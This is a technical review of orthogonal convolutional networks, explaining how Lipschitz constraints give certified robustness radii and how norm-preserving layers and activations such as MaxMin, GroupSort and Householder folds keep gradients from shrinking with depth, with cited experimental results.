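# Gradient norm preservation and depth in orthogonal convolutional networks

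## Lipschitz bounds, certified radii and orthogonal convolutions

An orthogonal convolutional network is an image classifier whose layers preserve the length of the vectors that pass through them. Like any convolutional network, it takes an image as a vector of pixel values, passes it through a stack of layers and returns one score per class, predicting the class with the highest score. Because the layers preserve length, a small change to the input can change the scores only slightly, so each prediction has a radius within which changes to the input provably cannot alter it. Training should also stay stable however many layers the network has, because the gradient (the vector of derivatives used to compute each weight update) keeps its length as it passes back through the stack.

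*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces interest in the first property to the discovery of adversarial examples, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to flip a trained network's answer. Training against known attacks helps, but it doesn't guarantee protection against new ones. Exact verification of an ordinary network is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for most networks of useful size. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input, gives guarantees, but they hold only with a chosen probability and each requires many passes through the network. A network with a known Lipschitz constant gives a deterministic guarantee in a single pass.

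### Stretching, Jacobians and singular values

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of inputs, where the double bars mean ordinary Euclidean length (the l2 norm). The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L that works, in other words the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A 1-Lipschitz function has a constant of at most 1 and never pushes two points further apart.

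For a differentiable function, the Lipschitz constant follows from the Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. Near a point x, a small input change δ changes the output by roughly Jδ. J maps a sphere of radius 1 to an ellipsoid (possibly a flattened one), and its singular values are the half-lengths of the ellipsoid's axes. The largest singular value is therefore the largest factor by which J can stretch any vector. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states that, for a function with one output on a convex domain (one without holes or dents), the Lipschitz constant equals the greatest gradient length in that domain. With several outputs, the constant is the greatest value that the Jacobian's largest singular value reaches in the domain. A linear layer x ↦ Wx + b has the same Jacobian W everywhere, so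 its constant is the largest singular value of W.

### From a margin to a certified radius

Let y be the network's vector of scores, t the correct class, and M the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest other score. If the network is 1-Lipschitz, shifting the input by a vector of length ε changes the scores by a vector Δ of length at most ε. The prediction can change only if the gap y_t − y_w closes for some other class w. This gap is at least M before the shift and changes by Δ_t − Δ_w. It shrinks most, by √2·ε, when Δ lowers the correct score by ε/√2, raises the score of w by ε/√2 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The prediction therefore cannot change if √2·ε < M, so the certified radius is M/√2.

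Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) prove in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* that an L-Lipschitz network keeps its prediction under any perturbation of ℓ2 norm ε if √2·L·ε < M, where M is the margin between the top two scores. For L = 1, this gives a certified radius of M/√2. Bounding the change in each score separately by ε gives only M/2. The larger radius is possible because ε bounds the ℓ2 norm of the two changes together, so the difference between the scores can change by at most √2·ε.

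The certified radius also depends on the last layer. Write the network as a 1-Lipschitz body g followed by a final matrix W with one row per class. The gap between classes t and w is then (W_t − W_w)·g(x) plus a constant, and it can change no faster than ‖W_t − W_w‖, the distance between the two rows. If the final layer is orthogonal, its rows are perpendicular and have length 1, so any two are √2 apart. In *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) kept the unit lengths but dropped the requirement that rows be perpendicular, and divided each gap by the actual distance between its rows. They argued that with 100 classes, as in CIFAR-100, each row must stay perpendicular to 99 others, so learning about one class disturbs what the layer has learned about the rest. On a plain network of 15 convolution layers, the change raised certified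 accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 4.71 percentage points.

Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose predictions provably do not change within a stated radius. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs it classifies correctly. Correctness is a separate requirement in certified accuracy because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable. Brau and colleagues note that a network that is confidently wrong about an image will get a certificate that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since an image without a certificate may still be safe.

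The customary radius is 36/255, or about 0.141, for pixel values from 0 to 1. Certifying it requires a margin of √2 × 0.141, or about 0.20. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, the attacker can change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to 36. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the attacker could change one value by 36 levels or every value by about two thirds of a level. This is a modest threat, and certified accuracy drops quickly at larger radii. At 108/255, which requires a margin of 0.60, Singla and colleagues put the loss for an earlier orthogonal network on CIFAR-10 at about 30 points.

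Many vision pipelines first divide the pixels by their standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.25, this division alone would multiply the Lipschitz constant by 4 and cut every certified radius to a quarter. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, got their best certified results without this normalization. Omitting it also let them describe all the networks in that comparison as at most 1-Lipschitz.

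### What happens when layers multiply

A margin is a poor measure of robustness unless the Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues show this by comparing two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of about 0.07 is enough to reduce it to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires a margin of only 0.34. The ResNet's margin falls at an average rate of roughly 146 per unit of distance, whereas the rate cannot exceed √2 in a 1-Lipschitz network with an orthogonal last layer.

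Training leaves an ordinary network with some Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value. The cheap way to bound it goes layer by layer. If g stretches distances by at most L_g, and f by at most L_f, then

‖f(g(x₁)) − f(g(x₂))‖ ≤ L_f · ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ L_f · L_g · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

Repeating the step through the whole stack gives the product bound: the network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants.

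The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is useless for certification when the layers are loosely constrained. If each of 40 layers has a constant of 2.1, the product is 2.1⁴⁰, or about 7.7 × 10¹². Certifying a radius of 36/255 would then require a margin of about 1.5 × 10¹². A margin of 10 would certify a radius of only around 10⁻¹², far smaller than a single brightness level (0.004).

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is a valid upper bound, but Li and colleagues call it "likely to be very loose". For example, suppose one layer doubles the horizontal coordinate and halves the vertical one, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the product bound is 4, but their composition is the identity, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The bound is tight only when the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches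 most, and this rarely holds exactly in a real network.

Rescaling doesn't solve the problem. Dividing both toy layers by 2 makes each 1-Lipschitz and lowers the bound on the pair to 1. But the pair then shrinks every input to a quarter of its size, so its true constant is 1/4. This makes it flatter than a bound of 1 requires. The same shrinkage attenuates the gradient as it passes back through the layers, as the next section explains.

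A function that is too flat also reduces the certified radius. In a two-class classifier, suppose the difference F between the two scores is 1-Lipschitz. Then |F(x)| is at most the distance from x to the decision boundary, so it can serve as a certified radius. Brau and colleagues point out that wherever the slope of F stays below 1, F grows more slowly than that distance, so the certified radius is smaller than the true distance.

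The product bound is exact for a stack of orthogonal layers. A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = QQᵀ = I, or equivalently if all its singular values equal 1. It rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. It stretches no direction more than any other, so successive layers have no most-stretched directions that could fail to align and make the bound loose. A product of any number of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

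The activations between the linear layers must also preserve the gradient norm. ReLU does not, because it sets negative values to zero. Orthogonal networks generally use MaxMin instead, which replaces each pair of values with their maximum and minimum. This only reorders the values, so the Jacobian at any given input is a permutation matrix, which is orthogonal.

### Orthogonal convolutions

A convolution slides a small filter over an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. It is linear in the image, so it is equivalent to multiplication by a matrix, its Jacobian. With 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 grid, a layer maps 65,536 numbers to 65,536 numbers, so its Jacobian has over four billion entries. Nearly all of them are zero, and the 36,864 weights of a 3 × 3 filter determine the rest. A convolution is orthogonal if its Jacobian is an orthogonal matrix.

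The orthogonality condition is hard to enforce because it applies to the huge matrix that represents the whole convolution. Trockman and Kolter stress that making the filter's small weight matrix orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal, because neighbouring filter positions overlap and their outputs interact. Li and colleagues argue that a convolution with a finite filter and zeros around the border can be orthogonal only if the filter is one pixel wide, so they let the filter wrap around to the opposite side of the image.

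When a layer's input and output sizes differ, its Jacobian U can only be semi-orthogonal. If the layer widens, with more outputs than inputs, UᵀU = I and it preserves the length of every input. If it narrows, UUᵀ = I and it preserves lengths in some directions and maps others to zero. The Lipschitz constant is 1 in both cases. The gradient travels back through Uᵀ, so a narrowing layer preserves its length and a widening layer may reduce it. The Lipschitz bound of 1 can therefore be loose for a network that widens and later narrows, even though each layer is semi-orthogonal. To halve the resolution without discarding anything, designers usually rearrange each 2 × 2 block of positions into four channels at one position, which is another permutation.

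Four constructions recur in experiments on depth. BCOP (block convolution orthogonal parameterization), from Li and colleagues, composes orthogonal filters of sizes 2 × 1 and 1 × 2 into one larger square filter. Trockman and Kolter's Cayley layer uses the Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per frequency, then makes each matrix orthogonal with the Cayley transform. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) introduces SOC, which starts from a filter whose Jacobian equals minus its transpose and applies the matrix exponential, which turns any such matrix into an orthogonal one. *LOT* (Xu, Li and Li, 2022) introduces layer-wise orthogonal training, which multiplies an unconstrained filter V by the inverse square root of VVᵀ, also frequency by frequency.

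Computers carry out these constructions only approximately, and the errors compound with depth, but they stay small even over many layers. Singla and Feizi truncate the exponential after 12 terms and prove that the error per layer is below about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, so in the worst case 40 layers would have a Lipschitz bound of about 1.0001. Trockman and Kolter ran random inputs through their layers and found that output lengths were within 0.001% of input lengths wherever the layer did not reduce the number of channels.

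### The test beds, and a puzzle

Nearly all the evidence comes from four image datasets. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, with 500 training images each. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, also with 500 training images each, at 64 × 64 pixels. ImageNet, in its standard form, has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and networks usually process them at around 224 × 224. Singla and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most methods for provable robustness did not scale to ImageNet-sized networks. That has since changed. Brau and colleagues cite deterministic certification on ImageNet from 2023 and LipNeXt, a 2026 design with versions that have billions of parameters.

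More classes make certification much harder. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues reached 72.16% clean accuracy and 58.26% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 in 2019. In 2022, Xu and colleagues reported 63.50% certified accuracy with LOT on CIFAR-10, but 34.59% on CIFAR-100 with a network of the same depth. Later work raised these numbers, partly by training on synthetic images from generative models, which Brau and colleagues credit with gains of up to 8 points in some cases.

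Certified accuracy has mostly levelled off or fallen as orthogonal networks have been made deeper, although in theory depth should help. Another orthogonal layer keeps the Lipschitz bound at 1 and preserves the gradient norm, and extra layers had long improved accuracy in ordinary image classifiers. Shortly before these deeper networks were built, Trockman and Kolter had suggested that orthogonal convolutions might show their real advantage only in networks deeper than the ones they had tried, where their layer beat 1-Lipschitz alternatives that need less compute by only a point or two of certified accuracy. Why has depth not helped, if gradients no longer vanish?

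## How bounded layers shrink gradients and orthogonal layers preserve them

Backpropagation starts from the loss, which measures how wrong the scores are, and works back towards the input one layer at a time. If a layer has Jacobian J and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output is the vector g, then by the chain rule the gradient with respect to its input is Jᵀg. The layer below multiplies that vector by its own transposed Jacobian, and so on down to the image.

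J and Jᵀ have the same nonzero singular values. In a 1-Lipschitz layer none of them exceeds 1, so

‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖g‖

and the gradient can keep its length or lose some, but never gain any. The loss depends on direction. If J has singular values 1 and 0.5, a gradient along the first axis comes through whole, one along the second comes through at half its length, and one midway between them keeps 79%. No layer further down can make up the loss, because every layer is under the same limit.

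Small losses in gradient norm compound across layers. If each layer keeps 90% of the norm, 1.5% is left after 40 layers. At 99% per layer, 67% is left. Over 10,000 layers, even 99.9% per layer leaves only about 0.005%, and each layer would have to keep 99.993% for half the norm to remain.

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, identified this shrinkage as the main obstacle to building expressive networks out of 1-Lipschitz layers, and Li and colleagues named it gradient norm attenuation. It slows training because layers near the input receive tiny gradients, as Singla and Feizi note in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022). It also flattens the function the network computes. Backpropagating from the difference between two scores, instead of from the loss, gives the slope of that difference with respect to the image. If that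 slope is only a few per cent of what the Lipschitz bound allows, the certified radii shrink accordingly. Multiplying the final scores by a large constant would restore the slope but raise the Lipschitz bound by the same factor, so the certified radii would not grow.

A layer with Jacobian J avoids shrinking gradients if it preserves their norm exactly, so that ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every gradient g. A stack of such layers also preserves the norm.

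### ReLU between orthogonal layers

ReLU can shrink the gradient even when the weights are orthogonal. At a given input, its Jacobian is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for every other unit, so backpropagation zeroes the gradient's entries at the units that are off. If half the units are off and the gradient is spread evenly over all units, it loses half its squared length, leaving 1/√2, or about 0.71, of its length. Forty such activations leave 2⁻²⁰ of the original length, roughly a millionth, even if every convolution between them is orthogonal. An ordinary network can compensate with weights that stretch the gradient, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't.

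Training seems to avoid some of the loss of gradient norm by keeping units positive. Anil and colleagues trained ReLU networks and sorting networks (described below) on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with orthonormal weights and a Lipschitz constant of at most 10. They then computed the largest singular value of each network's Jacobian over the training images. The sorting network came close to the limit of 10, while the ReLU network reached only about 8. Without a Lipschitz constraint, almost no ReLU unit was positive on more than 40% of the images. Under tighter constraints, units were positive more often, and in the worst case about 10% of them were positive on every image and so acted as linear functions of their inputs. Anil and colleagues didn't know how this affected the network's capacity, but they thought it looked like a serious compromise.

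### The linearity theorem

Anil and colleagues proved a theorem about the conflict between slope and nonlinearity. They consider a network f with a single output, whose weight matrices have no singular value above 1. Its activations are 1-Lipschitz, monotonic and elementwise, meaning that each output depends on only one input. ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all meet these conditions. They prove that if the gradient of f has length 1 at almost every input, then f is linear, up to an added constant.

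The proof runs backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen the gradient, and it reaches the input with length 1, so it must have length 1 at every stage. The last weight matrix is a single row w. Going back through the activation below it multiplies each entry wᵢ by that unit's slope dᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1. Both w and the rescaled row must have length 1, so subtracting one squared length from the other gives

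Σ (1 − dᵢ²) wᵢ² = 0.

No term in the sum is negative, so every term is zero. Each unit therefore either has slope exactly 1 or has zero weight and no effect on the output. The units that do affect the output add at most a constant to their inputs, so the last two weight matrices multiply into a single row. The same argument applies to each earlier activation in turn, so the whole network is one linear map.

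The absolute value function |x| is the simplest function that no network of this kind can represent, because its slope has magnitude 1 everywhere except at zero, but it isn't linear.

It is less clear how far this applies to classifiers, because the theorem concerns a slope of exactly 1 at almost every input, which an image classifier doesn't need. Anil and colleagues raise this point and address it with the MNIST experiment, where the ReLU network's slope stayed below the allowed maximum on a real task too. But MNIST is one small task, and the theorem doesn't quantify how much a classifier loses when its slope is 0.8 of the maximum.

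By a companion theorem, if a network with the same limit on its weights has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, every singular value of every weight matrix can be raised to 1 without changing the function. This is possible because the gradient already passes only through directions where the singular value is 1, and the output doesn't respond to changes in the other directions. Restricting the weights to orthonormal matrices therefore doesn't exclude any of these functions.

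### Sorting instead of clipping

An activation can be nonlinear and still preserve the gradient norm if it acts on several values together instead of on each one separately. GroupSort, which Anil and colleagues proposed, splits a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is MaxMin, which Chernodub and Nowicki had proposed in 2016 under another name. Groups of any size preserve the gradient norm because sorting only permutes the values. GroupSort is nonlinear because the permutation depends on the input.

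A small network that computes the absolute value is an example. Its first layer multiplies x by the column (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives x/√2 and −x/√2. MaxMin puts the larger value first, so the pair becomes |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. The last layer multiplies this pair by the row (1/√2, −1/√2), and the result is |x|. Both weight vectors have length 1, and the network's slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. If ReLU replaces MaxMin and the final row is changed to (1/√2, 1/√2), the network computes |x|/2, which has half the slope.

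Group size doesn't affect what such a network can represent. FullSort, Anil and colleagues' name for sorting the whole vector at once, can imitate MaxMin if biases first shift each pair of values into a separate range. MaxMin can imitate FullSort by running a bubble sort, but this takes many layers. The need for extra layers mattered in an experiment that estimated the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This distance equals the largest gap between the two distributions' averages that any 1-Lipschitz function can produce. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to widen the gap therefore gives a lower bound, and a higher estimate means a more expressive network. Anil and colleagues chose pairs of distributions with a true distance of exactly 1, for which the best function is a cone with slope 1.

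In 512 dimensions, ReLU networks scored 0.46 with three layers and 0.49 with seven. MaxMin networks scored 0.72 and 0.88, and FullSort reached 1.00 at both depths. Depth helped the MaxMin networks much more than the ReLU networks, as one would hope from an activation that preserves gradient norm. FullSort is often harder to train, however, and Li and colleagues chose MaxMin for their convolutional networks because it worked best in practice. Sorting activations are still in use. For example, *LipSSD* (2026) replaces ReLU with GroupSort to build an object detector with a known Lipschitz bound.

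Anil and colleagues also prove a universal approximation theorem: GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded set. The key step is showing that the maximum and minimum of two such networks are also such networks, because the two can run side by side and feed their outputs to a MaxMin pair, which returns both values. By a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions closed under maximum and minimum can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function on the set if it can also match any pair of values that the Lipschitz limit allows at two points. A single linear layer can match any such pair.

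The theorem doesn't directly cover orthogonal networks. It limits the largest absolute row sum of the weight matrices in all but the first layer, whereas orthogonal layers limit the largest singular value. The side-by-side step fails with singular values, because two matrices that each have norm 1 and act on the same input can have a norm of √2 when stacked. Anil and colleagues left open whether the theorem extends to this case, but they hadn't found a Lipschitz function that their networks with bounded singular values failed to approximate in practice. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) continued this line of work for inputs measured in the Euclidean norm. The side-by-side construction also needs ever wider layers, so it gives no guarantee for a convolutional network of fixed width, however deep.

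### Householder activations

MaxMin belongs to a larger family. Choose a vector v of length 1 and consider the hyperplane of points z with vᵀz = 0. The Householder activation, which Singla and colleagues introduced, leaves z alone if vᵀz is positive and otherwise reflects it in the hyperplane:

σ(z) = z if vᵀz > 0, and (I − 2vvᵀ)z if vᵀz ≤ 0.

This folds the space along the hyperplane, so every point ends up on the same side. A reflection is orthogonal, so the gradient keeps its length on both sides. The function is also continuous, because the reflection doesn't move points on the hyperplane.

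Suppose an activation applies one orthogonal matrix, Q₁, on one side of a hyperplane and a different one, Q₂, on the other. Singla and colleagues prove that it is continuous if and only if Q₂ = Q₁(I − 2vvᵀ), where v is the hyperplane's unit normal. The factor I − 2vvᵀ is a reflection, which has determinant −1, so the determinant of the Jacobian changes sign at every such boundary. In every continuous piecewise linear activation that preserves the gradient norm, including GroupSort, neighboring linear pieces therefore differ by a reflection.

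Folding a whole layer once adds little nonlinearity because it creates only two linear regions. Singla and colleagues therefore split the layer's m values into pairs, as MaxMin does, and fold each pair along its own line, which gives up to 2^(m/2) regions. An angle θ sets each line, and at θ = π/2 the fold is the same as MaxMin, swapping the two values whenever the first is smaller. Each pair of channels has one learned angle, shared across all image positions and initialized at π/2.

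The gain from learning the angle was largest in deep networks. On CIFAR-10, replacing MaxMin with the learned-angle activation raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 59.18% to 60.12% in a network with 5 convolution layers. At 20 layers, accuracy was about level (61.87% against 61.76%), and at 40 layers it rose from 54.39% to 58.12%. Both activations preserve the gradient norm exactly, so less gradient attenuation can't explain the 3.7-point gain at 40 layers.

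*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) notes that Householder networks inherit the universal approximation property from GroupSort. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021) proposes the layer x − (2/‖W‖²)·Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), which is a Householder activation when W has a single row and b = 0. So a layer that uses ReLU can preserve norms if the input also bypasses the ReLU. The linearity theorem doesn't apply because the full layer isn't elementwise. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) develops approximation results for 1-Lipschitz residual networks that use ReLU.

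### Layers that change size

A widening semi-orthogonal layer can shorten the gradient, and a little algebra gives the size of the loss. For a weight matrix W with gradient g at its output,

‖Wᵀg‖² = gᵀWWᵀg.

In a narrowing layer WWᵀ = I, so the gradient g keeps its full norm. In a widening layer WWᵀ projects onto the set of outputs that the layer can produce, and the part of g orthogonal to that set is lost. With n inputs and m outputs, a gradient in a random direction keeps on average n/m of its squared norm. Doubling the width therefore shrinks the gradient about as much as a ReLU with half its units off.

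Real gradients needn't point in random directions. In the absolute value network, the first layer widens from one value to two, but the gradient keeps its norm because the gradient coming back through MaxMin lies exactly along the layer's column. If ReLU replaces MaxMin, it zeroes one of the two entries, which reduces the gradient norm to 0.71, and the widening layer then projects it down to 0.5. At the other extreme, a widening layer with column (1, 0) followed by a narrowing layer with row (0, 1) maps every input to zero, even though both layers are semi-orthogonal.

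In the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues tested, the first convolution keeps the resolution and raises the channels from 3 to 32. This takes an image's 3,072 values to 32,768, so a random gradient would shrink to about 0.31 of its length. No weights lie below that layer, so the shrinkage doesn't slow training. It affects only the slope with respect to the image, and therefore how tight the certificate is. The second convolution halves the resolution by rearranging the 32 channels into 128 smaller ones, then filters those down to 32, so it narrows. The third goes from 32 channels to 64 at the same resolution, which takes 8,192 values to 16,384. Li and colleagues remark that usually only the first layer of such networks widens, but by this count the third does too, and it can shorten the gradient that reaches the two layers of weights below it.

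Later designs avoid that middle step by adding channels only where the resolution drops. In the usual scheme, as Singla and Feizi describe it, a layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid is first rearranged into 256 channels on a 16 × 16 grid, which keeps all 65,536 values. An orthogonal convolution then mixes the channels, and the network either keeps half of them or takes the larger value from each pair, leaving 128 channels and 32,768 values. In the backward pass, the gradient is filled with zeros for the discarded channels, or each entry goes to the larger value in its pair. Either way, its norm doesn't change. The forward pass does lose information, as it must in a classifier that outputs only 10 scores. For example, two images whose features differ only in the discarded half give every later layer the same input.

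Pooling can also preserve the gradient norm. *LipSSD* uses l2-norm pooling, in which each output is the length of the vector of values in a small window. This preserves the gradient norm only if the windows don't overlap, so that each piece of the gradient spreads over its own set of inputs and keeps its length. If the windows overlap, pieces land on the same inputs, where they can add up or cancel. The detector keeps one overlapping max-pooling layer from the original design, with 3 × 3 windows that move one position at a time, so each input can feed nine of them. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore 3, and the network's overall bound must include this factor.

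### How BCOP compared with layers that only bound the norm

Li and colleagues tested whether preserving gradient norms matters for convolutions by training the same networks with four kinds of layer, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Spectral normalization divides the filter by an estimate of the convolution's largest singular value and leaves the other singular values free to be smaller. Reshaped-kernel orthogonalization flattens the filter into a matrix, makes the matrix orthogonal, and scales it down enough to guarantee that the convolution is 1-Lipschitz, which is often more than necessary. Singular value clipping periodically lowers any singular value above 1 to 1. Their own layer, BCOP, is orthogonal by construction.

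They used two networks, both with MaxMin activations. The small one has two convolutions and two fully connected layers, and the large one has four convolutions and three fully connected layers. They trained with a loss that rewards a fixed margin and averaged each result over five runs. They also compared the singular values of the large network's second convolution before and after training.

| Layer type | Singular values after training | Certified, small network | Certified, large network | Clean, large network |
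|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization | many pushed to 0 | 48.03% | 53.64% | 67.51% |
| Reshaped-kernel orthogonalization | many pushed to 0 | 47.46% | 55.76% | 70.01% |
| Singular value clipping | most began near 0.5, some rose towards 1 | 47.59% | 53.61% | 69.65% |
| BCOP | all 1 | 50.01% | 58.72% | 72.41% |

On CIFAR-10 with a certified radius of 36/255, BCOP had the highest certified accuracy, by 2 points on the small network and 3 on the large one. Results varied between runs by about half a point or less. An earlier version of the paper had slightly lower figures for the large BCOP network. According to the final version, fixing a bug improved the results.

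Spectral normalization permits every singular value to be 1, but it can still drive some of them down, as a small example from Li and colleagues shows. Suppose a 2 × 2 diagonal matrix must maximize 2a + b, where a and b are its diagonal entries and neither may exceed 1. The best choice is a = b = 1. But each gradient step adds twice as much to a as to b, and normalization then divides both by a, the larger, so they settle at a = 1 and b = 0.5. The direction the loss favours most determines the divisor, and dividing by it shrinks the others. This example applies to normalization after each update. In their experiments, Li and colleagues normalized during the forward pass, which worked better but still left many singular values near 0. Anil and colleagues had already found that fully connected networks trained with spectral normalization rarely reach the point where every singular value is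 1.

The evidence for attenuation here is indirect, because Li and colleagues measured singular values and accuracy but not the gradient's length at each layer. A singular value of 0 also removes part of the forward signal, which could hurt accuracy even if gradients didn't shrink too much. The large network also has only seven weight layers, so a gradient that kept 90% of its length at each layer would still have 48% of it after all seven.

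A second experiment separated the two ingredients. The team trained networks with five convolutions to estimate the Wasserstein distance between real images and the output of an image generator. For STL-10, a set of colour photographs, the estimates (higher is better) were:

| | Spectral normalization | Reshaped kernel | BCOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7.06 | 7.82 | 8.28 |
| MaxMin | 7.39 | 8.95 | 9.91 |

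Switching from ReLU to MaxMin added 1.63 with BCOP but only 0.33 with spectral normalization, and the smaller gain is within the spread between runs. Orthogonal convolutions with ReLU did worse than the looser reshaped-kernel layers with MaxMin. Norm-preserving activations and convolutions each help little if the other shrinks the gradient. Norm preservation matters more in this task than in classification because the ideal function has slope 1 almost everywhere.

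In a control experiment in the earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues froze the BCOP convolutions at their random starting values and trained only the fully connected layers. Frozen orthogonal convolutions pass gradients back exactly as well as trained ones. With frozen convolutions, the deeper, large network had lower certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (27.47%) than the small one (36.44%). With trained convolutions, the large network reached 58.26% and the small one 50.01%.

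## Orthogonal initialization and the training of 10,000-layer networks

Evidence on networks much deeper than Li and colleagues' seven layers comes from research on initializing networks without a Lipschitz constraint. In these experiments, the weight matrices start out orthogonal but need not stay orthogonal during training.

### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks with no activation functions. Such a network computes one matrix product, so depth adds nothing to what it can represent. Depth still changes how the network learns, and for suitable starting weights the learning equations have exact solutions.

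They split the task into separate modes, each an input pattern paired with the output pattern it should produce, at some strength s. Suppose the layers line up so that modes don't mix, and layer i multiplies a given mode by aᵢ. The whole network multiplies the mode by the product u = a₁a₂…a_L, and the squared error on it is proportional to (s − u)². The gradient for one layer's aᵢ is proportional to (s − u) times the product of all the other a's. In a 100-layer network where every a is 0.9, that product is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 0.00003, and the network barely learns the mode. If every a is 1, the product is 1 at any depth.

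In a very deep network with L equal layers, the mode strength u grows at a rate proportional to L·u²·(s − u). The factor L appears because every layer pushes u in the same direction at each step. This would make deeper networks learn faster, but the best learning rate shrinks as 1/L and cancels the effect, so the number of steps stays finite as L goes to infinity. A very deep network still takes longer to learn a mode than a shallow network does, by a delay inversely proportional to the mode's initial strength.

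Saxe and colleagues tested this on MNIST with linear networks of 3 to 100 layers, each 1,000 units wide, trying 20 learning rates at every depth. The number of iterations needed to reach a fixed training error grew with depth when they drew each weight independently, at a scale that preserves the gradient's length on average, but not when they used random orthogonal matrices. The difference was small at around six layers. Deeper networks still needed more computation per iteration, and the target error was high by the standards of nonlinear networks.

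Independent weights fail here even though they preserve length on average. When Saxe and colleagues multiplied many random Gaussian matrices together, most singular values of the product were close to zero and a few were very large. Gradients in such a network vanish along most directions and explode along a few. Saxe and colleagues used the term dynamical isometry for the condition that avoids both problems, in which all the singular values of the input-output Jacobian, or as many as possible, are close to 1. A stack of orthogonal matrices meets this condition exactly.

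Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, later proved that with orthogonal starting weights, the width a deep linear network needs for efficient training doesn't depend on its depth. With Gaussian weights, the width must grow almost in proportion to the depth, and in narrower networks the loss hardly moves for a number of iterations that is exponential in a power of the depth. Their proof also shows that near-isometry lasts through training in linear networks. Each weight matrix moves by at most an amount inversely proportional to the depth, and the singular values of any partial product of layers stay within 10% of their starting value.

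### Mean field theory

These solutions don't apply to networks with activation functions. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, used mean field theory instead, which describes a very wide layer by the statistical distribution of its units.

Take a fully connected network of width N with activation φ. Each value that enters an activation is a bias plus a weighted sum of the N outputs below. Draw the weights at random with variance σ_w²/N and the biases with variance σ_b². For large N the sum is close to Gaussian with mean zero, so a single number, its variance q, describes the layer. If z is a standard normal variable, the variance at layer l follows from the variance at the layer below:

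q_l = σ_w² · E[φ(√q_{l−1} · z)²] + σ_b²

In many cases q settles within a few layers at a fixed point q*, where the formula returns the value put into it:

q* = σ_w² · E[φ(√q* · z)²] + σ_b²

The backward pass needs the slopes of the activation as well. One layer's Jacobian is DW, where W holds the weights and the diagonal matrix D holds the slope φ′ at each unit. At the fixed point the mean of its squared singular values is

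χ = σ_w² · E[φ′(√q* · z)²]

and the mean squared singular value of the whole L-layer Jacobian is χ^L. Gradients vanish exponentially if χ is below 1 and explode if it is above 1. At χ = 0.99, for example, 1,000 layers leave 0.004% of the squared gradient length. The condition χ = 1, called criticality, picks out a curve of pairs (σ_w, σ_b) for tanh and a single pair, σ_w² = 2 and σ_b = 0, for ReLU.

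Criticality fixes only the mean of a layer's squared singular values. For example, in a ReLU layer with orthogonal weights scaled by √2, half of the squared singular values are 2 and the other half, from the inactive units, are 0. Their mean is 1, but the layer stretches the gradient by √2 in half the directions and removes it in the rest.

The spread grows with depth because each critical layer adds variance. Pennington and colleagues derived the figures below using free probability, a theory of products of large random matrices. Here p is the share of units where the activation's slope is 1, and hard tanh clips its input to the range from −1 to 1.

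| Activation | Weights | Variance of the squared singular values after L layers |
|---|---|---|
| none | Gaussian | L |
| none | orthogonal | 0 |
| ReLU | Gaussian | 2L |
| ReLU | orthogonal | L |
| hard tanh | Gaussian | L/p |
| hard tanh | orthogonal | L(1 − p)/p |

For a 200-layer ReLU network with orthogonal weights, their formula gives a largest singular value of about 23. The mean squared singular value is still 1, so many of the others must be near zero.

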